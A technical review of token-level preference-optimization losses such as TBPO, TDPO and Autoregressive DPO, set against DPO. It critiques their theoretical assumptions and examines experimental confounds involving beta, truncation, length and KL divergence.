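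TDPO1's logit is a sum over token positions, and TBPO-A's logit at each position is the corresponding term of that sum. TDPO1 applies one sigmoid to the whole sum, while TBPO-A applies a sigmoid to each term.

Computing either correction exactly would take a lot of computation. TBPO-Q uses a small network to predict $\log Z$ from the language model's last hidden state, with no gradient flowing back into the language model. TBPO-A estimates the KL from a token drawn from the reference model. If the trained model makes that token $r$ times as likely as the reference does, the estimate is $r-1-\log r$, which is correct on average and never negative. On the same four GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29 minutes, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52 minutes.

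### Matching ratios with a Bregman divergence

TBPO trains the model to match the odds against the chosen token. The true odds are $R_{\text{data}}=(1-p_t)/p_t$, and the model's odds $R_t$ are the exponential of minus its logit. For a strictly convex function $h$, the Bregman divergence

$$B_h(R_{\text{data}}\,\|\,R_t)=h(R_{\text{data}})-h(R_t)-h'(R_t)\,(R_{\text{data}}-R_t)$$

is the gap between $h$ and its tangent line, and it is zero only when the two odds are equal. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, had already applied this idea to whole responses, with DPO as a special case.

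Nobody observes the true odds, so Nguyen and colleagues rearrange the divergence into a loss that needs only the model's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h'(R_t)R_t-h(R_t)-h'(1/R_t)\Big)\right],\qquad T=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

One choice of $h$ turns each term into $\log(1+R_t)$, the logistic loss in DPO. The default settings in *TokenRatio* give $(R_t+\log R_t-1)/4$ instead. Both losses act to raise the logit, with a gradient magnitude of 0.5 when the logit is zero. As the logit grows, this magnitude falls to zero for the logistic loss but only to 0.25 for the default loss, which therefore keeps raising the logit even at positions the model already ranks correctly. A comparison of DPO with TBPO under its default settings therefore involves a difference in the shape of the loss as well as its granularity.

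### The optimality theorem

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing the divergence is the optimal policy of the one-step objective. The divergence reaches zero only if the model's odds are correct for every pair of prefixes and next tokens. Correct odds fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two partial responses of the same length, and these ratios determine the policy.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent any policy, that the data cover every possible pair, that the prefix correction is exact, and that preferences follow the token-level preference model. In practice, the data usually contain one pair per prompt, and the correction is an estimate.

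"Optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. Even if every assumption held, TBPO would converge to the one-step policy, which, as with TDPO, does slightly worse on the RLHF objective than the policy DPO aims for.

### Positions that don't correspond

TBPO compares tokens at the same position, so an extra word early in one response misaligns everything after it. Suppose the chosen response is "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." and the rejected one is "The Danube river flows into the Caspian Sea." Counting each word as one token, TBPO compares "flows" with "river", "Black" with "the", and "Sea" with "Caspian". OTPO, from *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme*, avoids this because it matches tokens by meaning.

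The mismatch may do little harm when the logits are small. With beta at 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 1 nat gives a logit of 0.1 before the correction, and the logistic factor in the gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.475. This factor is then nearly the same for each token whichever token it is paired with, so the choice of pairing also contributes little useful information.

### Tokens beyond the shorter response

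TBPO's loss leaves out every token after the point where the shorter response ends, including the longer response's end marker. If the rejected response is worse because it rambles on, the loss may not include the rambling part.

Preference labels for whole responses usually still hold when a response is cut short. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, truncated the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, had a model complete it again, and scored the results with a reward model. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the setting. They also found that differences in quality appear early in the responses and grow more slowly later.

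Truncating the pairs can by itself change the results a lot. When Xiao and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on pairs truncated to equal length, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.9 to 24.7 for a base Mistral 7B model and from 16.9 to 28.4 for a base Llama 3 8B model. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model, it rose from 65.9 to 70.4, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3 to 29.1. *TokenRatio* includes no control with DPO or TDPO trained on truncated pairs, so truncation may account for part of TBPO's improvement.

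### One label for every step

TBPO treats the preference label on whole responses as evidence at every token position, even though a solution can be correct for six steps and go wrong at the seventh.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) made a similar assumption when they trained a reward model on prefixes in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. They acknowledged that people would find unfinished texts hard to compare. They also proved that, given unlimited data, a model trained on labels assigned under this assumption learns the probability that a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second, averaged over the prefixes' continuations in the data.

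That quantity is sensible but differs from what TBPO assumes. The table uses the two-token model from earlier, where only "A C" earns a reward of 2 and beta is 1. It shows the probability that "A C" wins against "B C" at each position, if the data come from the reference model.

| Source of the probability | A against B | C after A against C after B |
|---|---|---|
| TBPO-Q's model | 0.731 | 0.881 |
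| TBPO-A's model | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Labels on whole responses | 0.690 | 0.881 |

TBPO-Q comes close, but at the first position it applies the sigmoid to an average reward, while the labels average the sigmoid over possible endings. With unlimited data, it would therefore learn to write A with probability 0.690 instead of the theorem's 0.731. TBPO-A is further off at the second position because it counts only what C adds, whereas the label also reflects the earlier choice of A.

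Nguyen and colleagues say the two versions get similar results because both estimate the same correction. The table also contradicts this explanation, since only TBPO-Q's correction includes the values of the two prefixes.

A wrong label is also wrong at every position. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the responses in 10% of the pairs, TBPO's average over six benchmarks fell by about 2.9 points. They didn't train the other methods on the swapped data, so it is unclear whether TBPO is more or less sensitive to bad labels than DPO.

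### The product rule

To connect positions to responses, *TokenRatio* multiplies the probabilities:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

Suppose both responses have two tokens and are tied at each position. The first response then wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so does the second. These probabilities should add up to one, since an annotator has to pick one response, but they add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is the probability that each response wins one position. With 100 tied positions, the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to only about $10^{-30}$.

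The product is the probability that one response wins at every position. Human labels don't record whether that happens, so they can't satisfy the theorem's assumption about preferences. The derivation of the loss also relies on the rule, because it replaces labels on the first $t$ tokens with labels on whole responses.

We could repair the rule by dividing each product by the sum of the two orders. If $u_t$ is the logit at position $t$, this gives

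$$\frac{\prod_t\sigma(u_t)}{\prod_t\sigma(u_t)+\prod_t\sigma(-u_t)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t u_t\Big)$$

This is again a single sigmoid of a sum. For TBPO-A, when the responses have equal length, it is exactly TDPO's preference model, so the repair brings back the response-level model that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to replace.

### The surrogate defence and the prefix ablation

Nguyen and colleagues anticipate some of these concerns. They call TBPO a "principled subsequence-level surrogate" and don't assume that better local choices always produce a better response. They argue that it does more than copy the label to every step, because each comparison depends on a growing prefix and the correction stops a single token from getting credit for the whole difference.

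This is a reasonable defence of TBPO as a training heuristic, but it weakens the theorem somewhat. The printed loss applies the same label at every position, so much depends on the correction. An ablation tests the correction by training Llama 3 8B with $w_t$ fixed at 1, which removes the offset.

| Method | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DPO | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the correction | 68.37 |
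| TBPO-Q | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 |

The correction accounts for about half of the improvement over DPO. The other half could come from the comparison at each position, the truncation or the different loss. The loss alone probably doesn't explain it, since a whole-response method from the same Bregman family scored 65.72. The uncorrected version's lead over TDPO could easily be noise, because each average has a standard error of roughly 0.45, based on the standard errors for the separate benchmarks.

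### Autoregressive DPO

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, make a related objection. The original derivation treats a response as a single object and splits it into tokens only after the loss is complete. They split it earlier, by giving every prefix its own reward before applying the Bradley–Terry model. They also multiply the probabilities across positions, so the product rule's problem applies here too. The resulting loss is

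$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{w,t}-\beta\,\ell_{l,t}\big)\right]$$

Autoregressive DPO moves DPO's sum over tokens from inside the sigmoid to outside it. (Its paper abbreviates it as ADPO, but it is unrelated to Saini and colleagues' mask for common tokens.) With a logistic loss and no prefix correction, TBPO would be the same as Autoregressive DPO except for TBPO's averaging and truncation.

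Autoregressive DPO has no correction because the derivation subtracts each prefix's normalizing term from the reward. The subtraction leaves the next-token policy unchanged, but it changes the predicted preferences because the two responses have different prefixes. In the two-token model, it lowers the probability that C after A beats C after B from 0.881 to 0.638. Oi and colleagues nevertheless treat the rewards before and after the subtraction as equivalent.

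They also state that the derivation preserves the optimal policy of RLHF. This holds only if each token's reward includes the value of what can follow. If the whole reward is on C, their formula for the next token gives A a probability of 0.5, while the optimal policy gives it 0.807.

Moving the sum makes the gradient weight fall much more slowly as the log-ratio gap grows. Suppose beta is 0.1 and each of 100 positions has a gap of 0.22 nats. DPO's logit is 2.2, so its gradient weight has fallen to 0.1. In Autoregressive DPO, each logit is only 0.022 and the weight is still 0.49. The same beta therefore allows much more divergence.

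The new loss also favours spreading the change evenly across tokens. If the logits at two positions add up to 2.2, the loss is 0.57 when they are equal and 0.80 when one is 2.2 and the other is zero. DPO's loss is 0.11 in both cases. The new loss therefore discourages extreme changes at single tokens, but it fits poorly with the idea that a few tokens determine which response is better.

Oi and colleagues also tried comparing longer segments, using either fixed windows of tokens or dividing each response into a set number of equal parts. Equal parts are matched by relative position, so no tokens are dropped. The table gives GSM8K accuracy and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

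| Comparisons per pair | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 86.96 | 67.78 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 87.95 | 68.61 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 87.26 | 68.84 | 44.1 |
| 128 | 89.16 | 69.83 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 88.10 | 69.98 | 44.6 |
| 512 | 88.02 | 70.36 | 44.7 |
| One per token | 88.48 | 70.36 | 45.8 |

Finer comparisons generally helped, but most of the gain didn't require comparing single tokens. In chat, 16 segments gave about 70% of the largest gain, and a 300-token answer split into 16 segments has about 19 tokens in each. The settings with 256 and 512 segments are odd, because a response with fewer tokens than segments leaves some segments empty. The loss then compares a token in one response with nothing in the other.

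Autoregressive DPO kept its advantage on GSM8K when beta changed. Oi and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on four models, and the best Autoregressive DPO result beat the best DPO result by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Smaller values, such as the 0.1 common elsewhere, would have let DPO move further from the reference, but they didn't report any. Moving further may also have side effects. On the harder MATH problems, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 41.2%, while its average answer became almost two and a half times as long.

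## What experiments show about divergence, diversity and quality

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues reported that TDPO achieved more reward than DPO for a given divergence from the reference model, and produced more varied responses and better answers. Later tests by other groups reproduced some of these results and contradicted others. Very few experiments compare methods at the same divergence, so a better score may come from finer control over tokens or only from how far the model moved from the reference.

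### The measures

The sequential KL along a fixed response from the preference data measures how much training has changed the model at that response's prefixes. The reverse sequential KL, averaged over the model's own samples, equals the KL in the RLHF objective. The two can differ greatly when training makes a rejected response unlikely. Suppose the model reaches one of that response's later prefixes in only one sample out of 1,000. A next-token KL of 5 nats at that prefix adds 5 nats to the sequential KL along the rejected response, but only 0.005 nats to the average over the model's own samples.

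Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The usual estimate draws $N$ responses to a prompt and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$\hat H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Some versions also divide by the length of the response. A high value can mean that the model can give many good answers, but a model that writes nonsense also scores highly.

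Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the responses to one prompt have in common, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8. Distinct-1 usually falls as a text gets longer, because long texts reuse common words.

For code, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes its tests. If $c$ out of $n$ samples pass, the estimate is

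$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 5 of a model's 100 programs are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A model can therefore score well on pass@100 by trying enough different approaches to succeed once, even if it is too unreliable to score well on pass@1.

Judged win rates can be corrected for length, as on AlpacaEval 2. Nguyen and colleagues estimate their length-controlled rate from the regression

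$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\Delta\theta+\lambda\,g(\Delta\ell)+u_x\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in quality between the two systems, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $g$ limits the effect of extreme differences and $u_x$ allows for the prompt. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero gives the controlled rate. If two systems are equally good but greater length adds 0.4 inside the sigmoid, the longer-winded one has a raw win rate of 60% and a controlled one of 50%.

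### Divergence and reward on film reviews

Zeng and colleagues first tested TDPO by training GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, to write positive film reviews. During DPO training with beta at 0.1, the sequential KL grew much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. TDPO2 kept the two more balanced than DPO did. TDPO1 balanced them less well than TDPO2 because its loss encourages divergence along the chosen response.

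They suggest that the imbalance may be related to the mode-seeking reverse KL in DPO's objective. But the DPO loss contains no KL term, and its gradient is a simpler explanation. The size of the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as chosen tokens become more likely and grows as rejected ones become less likely. If both tokens start at 0.5 and training moves the chosen one to 0.9 and the rejected one to 0.1, the gradient on the rejected token becomes nine times as large as the one on the chosen token.

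It is less clear whether the imbalance does harm. Zeng and colleagues argue that it reduces language ability and diversity. But a model trained to avoid rejected responses rarely reaches their later prefixes, so divergence there matters mainly if it spreads through shared parameters to text the model does write.

The stronger evidence for TDPO is a plot of reward against divergence, which is much more informative than a comparison of final scores. Zeng and colleagues evaluated each model every 100 training steps, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at low KL, and TDPO2 did best. However, the researchers tested DPO with only one value of beta and TDPO2 with several values of alpha, so TDPO2 had more chances to find a good setting.

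Christopoulou and colleagues later repeated the task with the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and the same classifier. They sampled two continuations of each review's opening words and used the classifier to pick the preferred one. They trained models with each method, using beta values from 0.01 to 20, and measured the KL divergence on each model's own samples.

In Christopoulou and colleagues' test, TDPO1 again reached higher rewards than DPO, at a larger KL. TDPO2 had a slightly larger KL than TDPO1 and no higher reward, which reverses the order in the original experiment. One possible reason is that Christopoulou and colleagues set alpha to 0.7, which they describe as the best reported value for this dataset, whereas Zeng and colleagues settled on 0.5.

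SimPO, which has no reference model or token weights, reached rewards similar to TDPO1's. MaPO, the fixed-mask version of SparsePO, matched them both and did better than DPO at moderate KL. The learned masks allowed much larger divergence without much change in reward. This is not an advantage in itself, because the KL penalty is meant to get the reward with as little divergence as possible. The rerun suggests that DPO can be improved on for this task, but SimPO's result shows that doing so doesn't require control over individual tokens.

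### Diversity in dialogue

TDPO's best-known diversity result comes from the Anthropic HH dataset. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses to make a reference model, then trained it with four losses. To measure entropy, they drew 25 responses using nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each step.

| Method | Accuracy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
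| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO2 has both the highest accuracy and the highest entropy, so this test showed no trade-off between the two. But the table doesn't give the reference model's entropy, so we can't tell whether TDPO2 preserved the diversity that DPO lost or became more random than the model it started from. The scale is also unclear, because Zeng and colleagues give no formula for entropy. If the figures are nats per token, TDPO2's 4.915 corresponds to an even choice among about 136 tokens at every step, which would be a lot for coherent dialogue. The equivalent for DPO is about 24 tokens.

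It is also unclear what "accuracy" means. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen ones in the test set. If it is the usual share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, changing beta alone could produce a difference this large. In the study by Liu, Liu and Cohan described earlier, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's ranking accuracy on one model by 11 points.

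The f-DPO baseline shows how misleading a shared beta can be. f-DPO, by Wang and colleagues (2023), replaces the reverse KL in the RLHF objective with another divergence. With the forward KL, the log-ratio of each response in the DPO loss becomes

$$-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

With beta at 0.1, f-DPO predicts a preference with probability 0.9 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3.1 nats, even if the chosen response's hasn't changed. DPO needs the two changes to differ by 22 nats. The f-DPO model can therefore stop after moving much less. We would expect such a model to have high entropy and low accuracy, whichever direction of KL is better. A fair test of forward KL would tune beta separately for f-DPO.

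Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity again in 2026, using five responses to each of 100 UltraFeedback prompts. This time TDPO resembled DPO. Both had lower entropy and higher self-BLEU than a model trained only on the chosen responses, so their answers to the same prompt were more alike. TIS-DPO had the lowest entropy and the highest self-BLEU of all. TDPO did not repeat the large entropy advantage it had shown on Anthropic HH.

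TBPO, the paper's own method, had the best combination of scores. But its answers on other test sets were shorter than those of competing methods, and shorter answers tend to have a higher Distinct-1. The supervised model wrote the longest answers on those test sets and had a lower Distinct-1 here, even though its entropy was high. Cutting all responses to the same length would show how much of the difference in Distinct-1 comes from vocabulary rather than length.

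### Diversity in summaries and code

The results for summarization are slightly different. Christopoulou and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts and sampled five summaries for each of 120 test posts, at four temperatures. SparsePO's summaries were closer to the reference summaries in wording and meaning than the baselines', at a similar self-BLEU, but did worse on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the post. At a temperature of 1, all the methods performed about the same.

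This comparison is confounded because DPO, TDPO and MaPO used a beta of 0.5, while SparsePO used 0.1. SparsePO's mask also rescales the coefficient on each token by an unknown amount, so the beta values don't show which method kept its model closer to the reference.

The code experiment was better controlled in one respect, because Christopoulou and colleagues tried eight values of beta for each method. After training StarCoder-1B, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem in two benchmarks, HumanEval (164 problems) and the MBPP test set (500 problems).

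| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| TDPO1 | 14.46 | 46.34 | 21.58 | 61.60 |
| TDPO2 | 13.30 | 45.73 | 19.93 | 62.00 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

DPO had the best HumanEval scores, tied with TDPO1 at pass@100. TDPO2 scored below DPO on both benchmarks at pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. The gap widened from 1.3 or 1.4 points at pass@1 to more than 2 points at pass@10 on both benchmarks, whereas we would expect it to shrink with more samples if TDPO2's solutions were more varied. At pass@100 the gap was only one HumanEval problem and two MBPP problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about variety.

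Christopoulou and colleagues take SparsePO's higher pass@100 on MBPP as a possible sign of diversity. The SparsePO model solved 12 more of the 500 MBPP problems than DPO, but six fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. They chose the beta with the best pass@10 on HumanEval and then reported results on the same benchmark, which biases the HumanEval scores upward. They did this for every method, so it doesn't explain DPO's lead there.

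### General benchmarks

Divergence alone does not show whether a model has lost useful abilities. To check for such losses, Christopoulou and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic HH and tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tests. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The last two columns are averages calculated from their results. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

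| Training | Overall average | IFEval | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 7.22 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 5.74 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| TDPO1 | 5.71 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| TDPO2 | 5.32 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| MaPO | 6.45 | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 6.65 | 17.6 | 2.3 |

The supervised model, trained only on chosen responses, had the best overall average. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that preference training sacrifices some general ability. Most of the loss is on IFEval, which counts twice in the overall average. On the other five tests, every model scored so close to chance that their ranking means little. TDPO2 had the worst overall average of the preference methods in the table, but the second-best average on those five tests.

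SparsePO's smaller loss may partly reflect its learning rate, which was half the usual rate for the preference methods. The lower rate may have kept its model closer to the supervised model, which scored best. But MaPO did almost as well and has no separate learning rate listed, so the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. The experiment also didn't measure whether training on helpful and harmless responses made the model more helpful or harmless.

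An ablation with a smaller Pythia model gives another reason for caution. The learned mask averaged 8.14 on the leaderboard, and a random mask averaged 7.51. But when only the learned mask's weight decay (a setting that discourages large parameters) was changed, its average ranged from 7.46 to 8.14, so with one setting it did slightly worse than the random mask.

The larger models that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored well above chance on most benchmarks. The averages below cover six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, appears separately because it accounts for much of the difference between the two models.

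| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |

TDPO beat DPO by 1.7 points on Llama and lost by 0.9 on Mistral. The loss on Mistral is entirely due to mathematics, since without GSM8K TDPO averages 64.4 and DPO 64.2. TIS-DPO was slightly ahead of DPO on both models, by much less than in the original safety experiments. Here it was used to train for general chat, where its original results were also more modest.

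These differences could change with another training run. The table reports one result for each method, and the published standard errors reflect the limited number of test questions but not variation between runs. The two models also had different training pairs, so the change in TDPO's rank may come from the data as much as from the model.

### Judged answers

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from their Pythia models with the chosen responses in Anthropic HH. DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half the comparisons at a temperature of 0.75. On MT-Bench, TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the supervised model, DPO, TDPO1 and a model trained with PPO. Zeng and colleagues didn't report response lengths or length-controlled win rates, so part of TDPO2's lead could come from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

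In their tests of Llama 3 8B, Nguyen and colleagues had two judges rate 200 Anthropic HH responses. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's response to the one humans had preferred in the dataset.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| TDPO | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0% | 92.3% |
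| TBPO-A | 96.0% | 98.0% |

TDPO leads DPO by 3 to 4 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The judges also disagree on whether supervised training alone did better than DPO. All of the models beat the dataset's responses so easily that win rates against those responses don't separate the stronger models well.

The MT-Bench comparisons are more demanding because judges compare the models' answers directly. With ties counting as half a win, TBPO-Q scored 73% to 77% against DPO, depending on the judge, and 66% to 68% against TDPO. These results are good evidence for TBPO's answers, subject to the differences in loss shape and response truncation discussed earlier, and they indirectly suggest that TDPO's answers were better than DPO's. The two judges agreed on 71% of individual comparisons but ranked the three opponents in the same order.

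*Se-DPO* reports the most striking gains and the clearest sign of a drawback. It compares credits that a network keeps updating with credits frozen early in training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the best and worst as the training pair.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
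|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Frozen credit | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Updated credit | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Keeping the per-token credit frozen barely improved on DPO. Updating it raised scores over DPO by 5.5 to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7.1 to 12.2 points on Arena-Hard. With ArmoRM labels, the average AlpacaEval answer also became 21% longer, but the length-controlled score still rose from 38.2 to 47.4. By the regression's estimate, length therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

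With both sets of labels, the MT-Bench score fell below the starting model's. A drop from 8.2 to 6.9 is much larger than the differences MT-Bench usually fails to detect. With PairRM labels, the model scored at least 9.4 in writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 3.9 to 4.6 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. *Se-DPO* doesn't report DPO's scores by category. If DPO did equally well in the other five categories, its overall score of 8.0 implies an average of about 5.9 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, compared with 4.3 for updated credit.

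One possible explanation is that updated credit moved the model further from the reference, which improved its open-ended answers but damaged its reasoning. This is a guess, because the tables don't include KL. It would also explain why the loss on MT-Bench did not appear in the smaller models, which the researchers trained with LoRA. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.9 with DPO to 8.3 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and went from 8.0 to 7.9 on Gemma-2-2B. But the DPO baselines for those models used settings from another paper, so differences in training may also account for part of the small-model results.

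### Fairness of the comparisons

All of these results come from papers that propose a method. Liu, Liu and Cohan didn't propose a competing loss, but they tested only ordinary DPO. The closest thing to a neutral test is a paper's comparison of two methods that its researchers didn't invent. Christopoulou and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either DPO or TDPO. Between them, they found TDPO ahead of DPO on film-review reward, Llama benchmarks and judged dialogue, and behind on code, Mistral benchmarks and the Pythia leaderboard. *TGDPO* reported very similar results for the two. These comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for either method.

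| Experiment | Model size | Beta for DPO | Comparison at equal KL | Judge | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO, film reviews | Under 1B | 0.1 only | Reward plotted against KL | Sentiment classifier | Not reported |
| TDPO, dialogue | 2.8B | 0.1 only | No | GPT-4 | Not reported |
| SparsePO, film reviews | Under 1B | 0.01 to 20 | Reward plotted against KL | Sentiment classifier | Not reported |
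| SparsePO, code | 1B | Best of eight values | No | Program tests | Not reported |
| TBPO | 7B and 8B | 0.1 only | No | Two language models | Reported and controlled for |
| Se-DPO | 2B to 8B | Taken from an earlier paper | No | Language model | Longer with updated credit on the 8B model |

The experiment with the widest range of betas used the smallest model and the easiest task. None of these experiments shows how DPO performs across a range of betas on chat models, where token-level methods have their largest reported gains. Both chat models in Liu, Liu and Cohan's study did best with a beta much smaller than 0.1, so a DPO baseline at 0.1 may be well below its best.

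Using the same beta for both methods doesn't solve the problem, as f-DPO shows. Token weights create a similar difficulty because uneven weights let the model reach a given prediction with less total change in its log-ratios. This is true even if the weights average to one, as they do in Huang and colleagues' AttentionPO.

To see why, return to the simplified picture in which training takes small gradient steps on the log-ratios of one response. If the weights $\omega_t$ average one and have variance $v$, then when the logit reaches $m$,

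$$\ell_t=\frac{m\,\omega_t}{\beta\sum_u\omega_u^2},\qquad \sum_t\ell_t=\frac{m}{\beta(1+v)}$$

DPO would need a beta of $\beta(1+v)$ to stop at the same total. Suppose a response has two tokens, beta is 0.1 and the target logit is 0.2. Equal weights give both tokens a log-ratio of 1, for a total of 2. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2 give log-ratios of 1.10 and 0.12, for a total of 1.22.

AttentionPO's weights are far more uneven. In the chosen responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weights' standard deviation is roughly 4.5 times their mean, so $v$ is about 20. By this measure, AttentionPO's beta of 0.005 corresponds to a DPO beta of about 0.1. If we compare the root-mean-square size of the log-ratios instead of their total, the equivalent beta is about 0.023. No single conversion is right for every purpose, so measuring the divergence of the trained models is better than trying to equalize their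 settings.

### An experiment to separate finer control from a different beta

A fair test would train DPO and the token-level method with the same chat model, preference pairs and optimizer. Researchers would run both at, say, eight values of beta from 0.005 to 1, tune the learning rate for both, and repeat each run with several seeds. At regular checkpoints, they would sample answers to new prompts and measure the reverse KL, using the exact next-token estimator from Amini and colleagues to reduce noise. The main result would be a plot of answer quality against KL for each method.

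Suppose that with beta at 0.1, DPO wins 50% of comparisons at a KL of 30 nats, and the token-level method wins 54% at 20 nats. If DPO with a beta of 0.2 also wins 54% at 20 nats, the method has only changed the effective beta. If DPO never gets above 51% at 20 nats, the method achieves a higher win rate at that KL than adjusting beta can.

Any benefit from per-token weighting might still not come from finer control, because a weighting method can also change the balance between the two responses or the shape of the loss. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response, then sweeping beta again, would test for this. The shuffle keeps each response's average weight, variance and total, but removes the link between a weight and its token. Where both responses share an opening, weights that match across the two should still match after the shuffle, so that the log-ratios there still cancel.

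TDPO2 needs a different experimental control because it has no weights to shuffle. Its KL term changes how strongly each pair affects training and pulls the model towards the reference along the rejected response. Stopping the gradient through both KLs would leave only the first effect. Another version could test whether rejected responses are a good place to control divergence by applying a KL penalty to the model's own samples, as HyPO does.

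Diversity needs a separate comparison because raising the sampling temperature can make any model's answers more varied. Researchers should sample from every model at several temperatures, cut the answers to equal length, and compare self-BLEU at equal quality. They should also report the reference model's scores to show whether a method preserves diversity or adds randomness.

The test sets would have to be much larger than most of those above. Near a win rate of 50%, 200 comparisons give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes 2,500 comparisons. At least two judge models should compare the answers in both orders, and people should rate a subset.

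The experiment should also check which tokens diverge. Minimal-edit pairs are useful because they show which words an editor changed and which facts should stay the same. Researchers could compare two models with the same total KL and measure how much of it falls on the tokens that state those facts. At the same total KL, a method with finer control should be more reliable than DPO at changing the tone of a response without changing, for example, a drug dosage.
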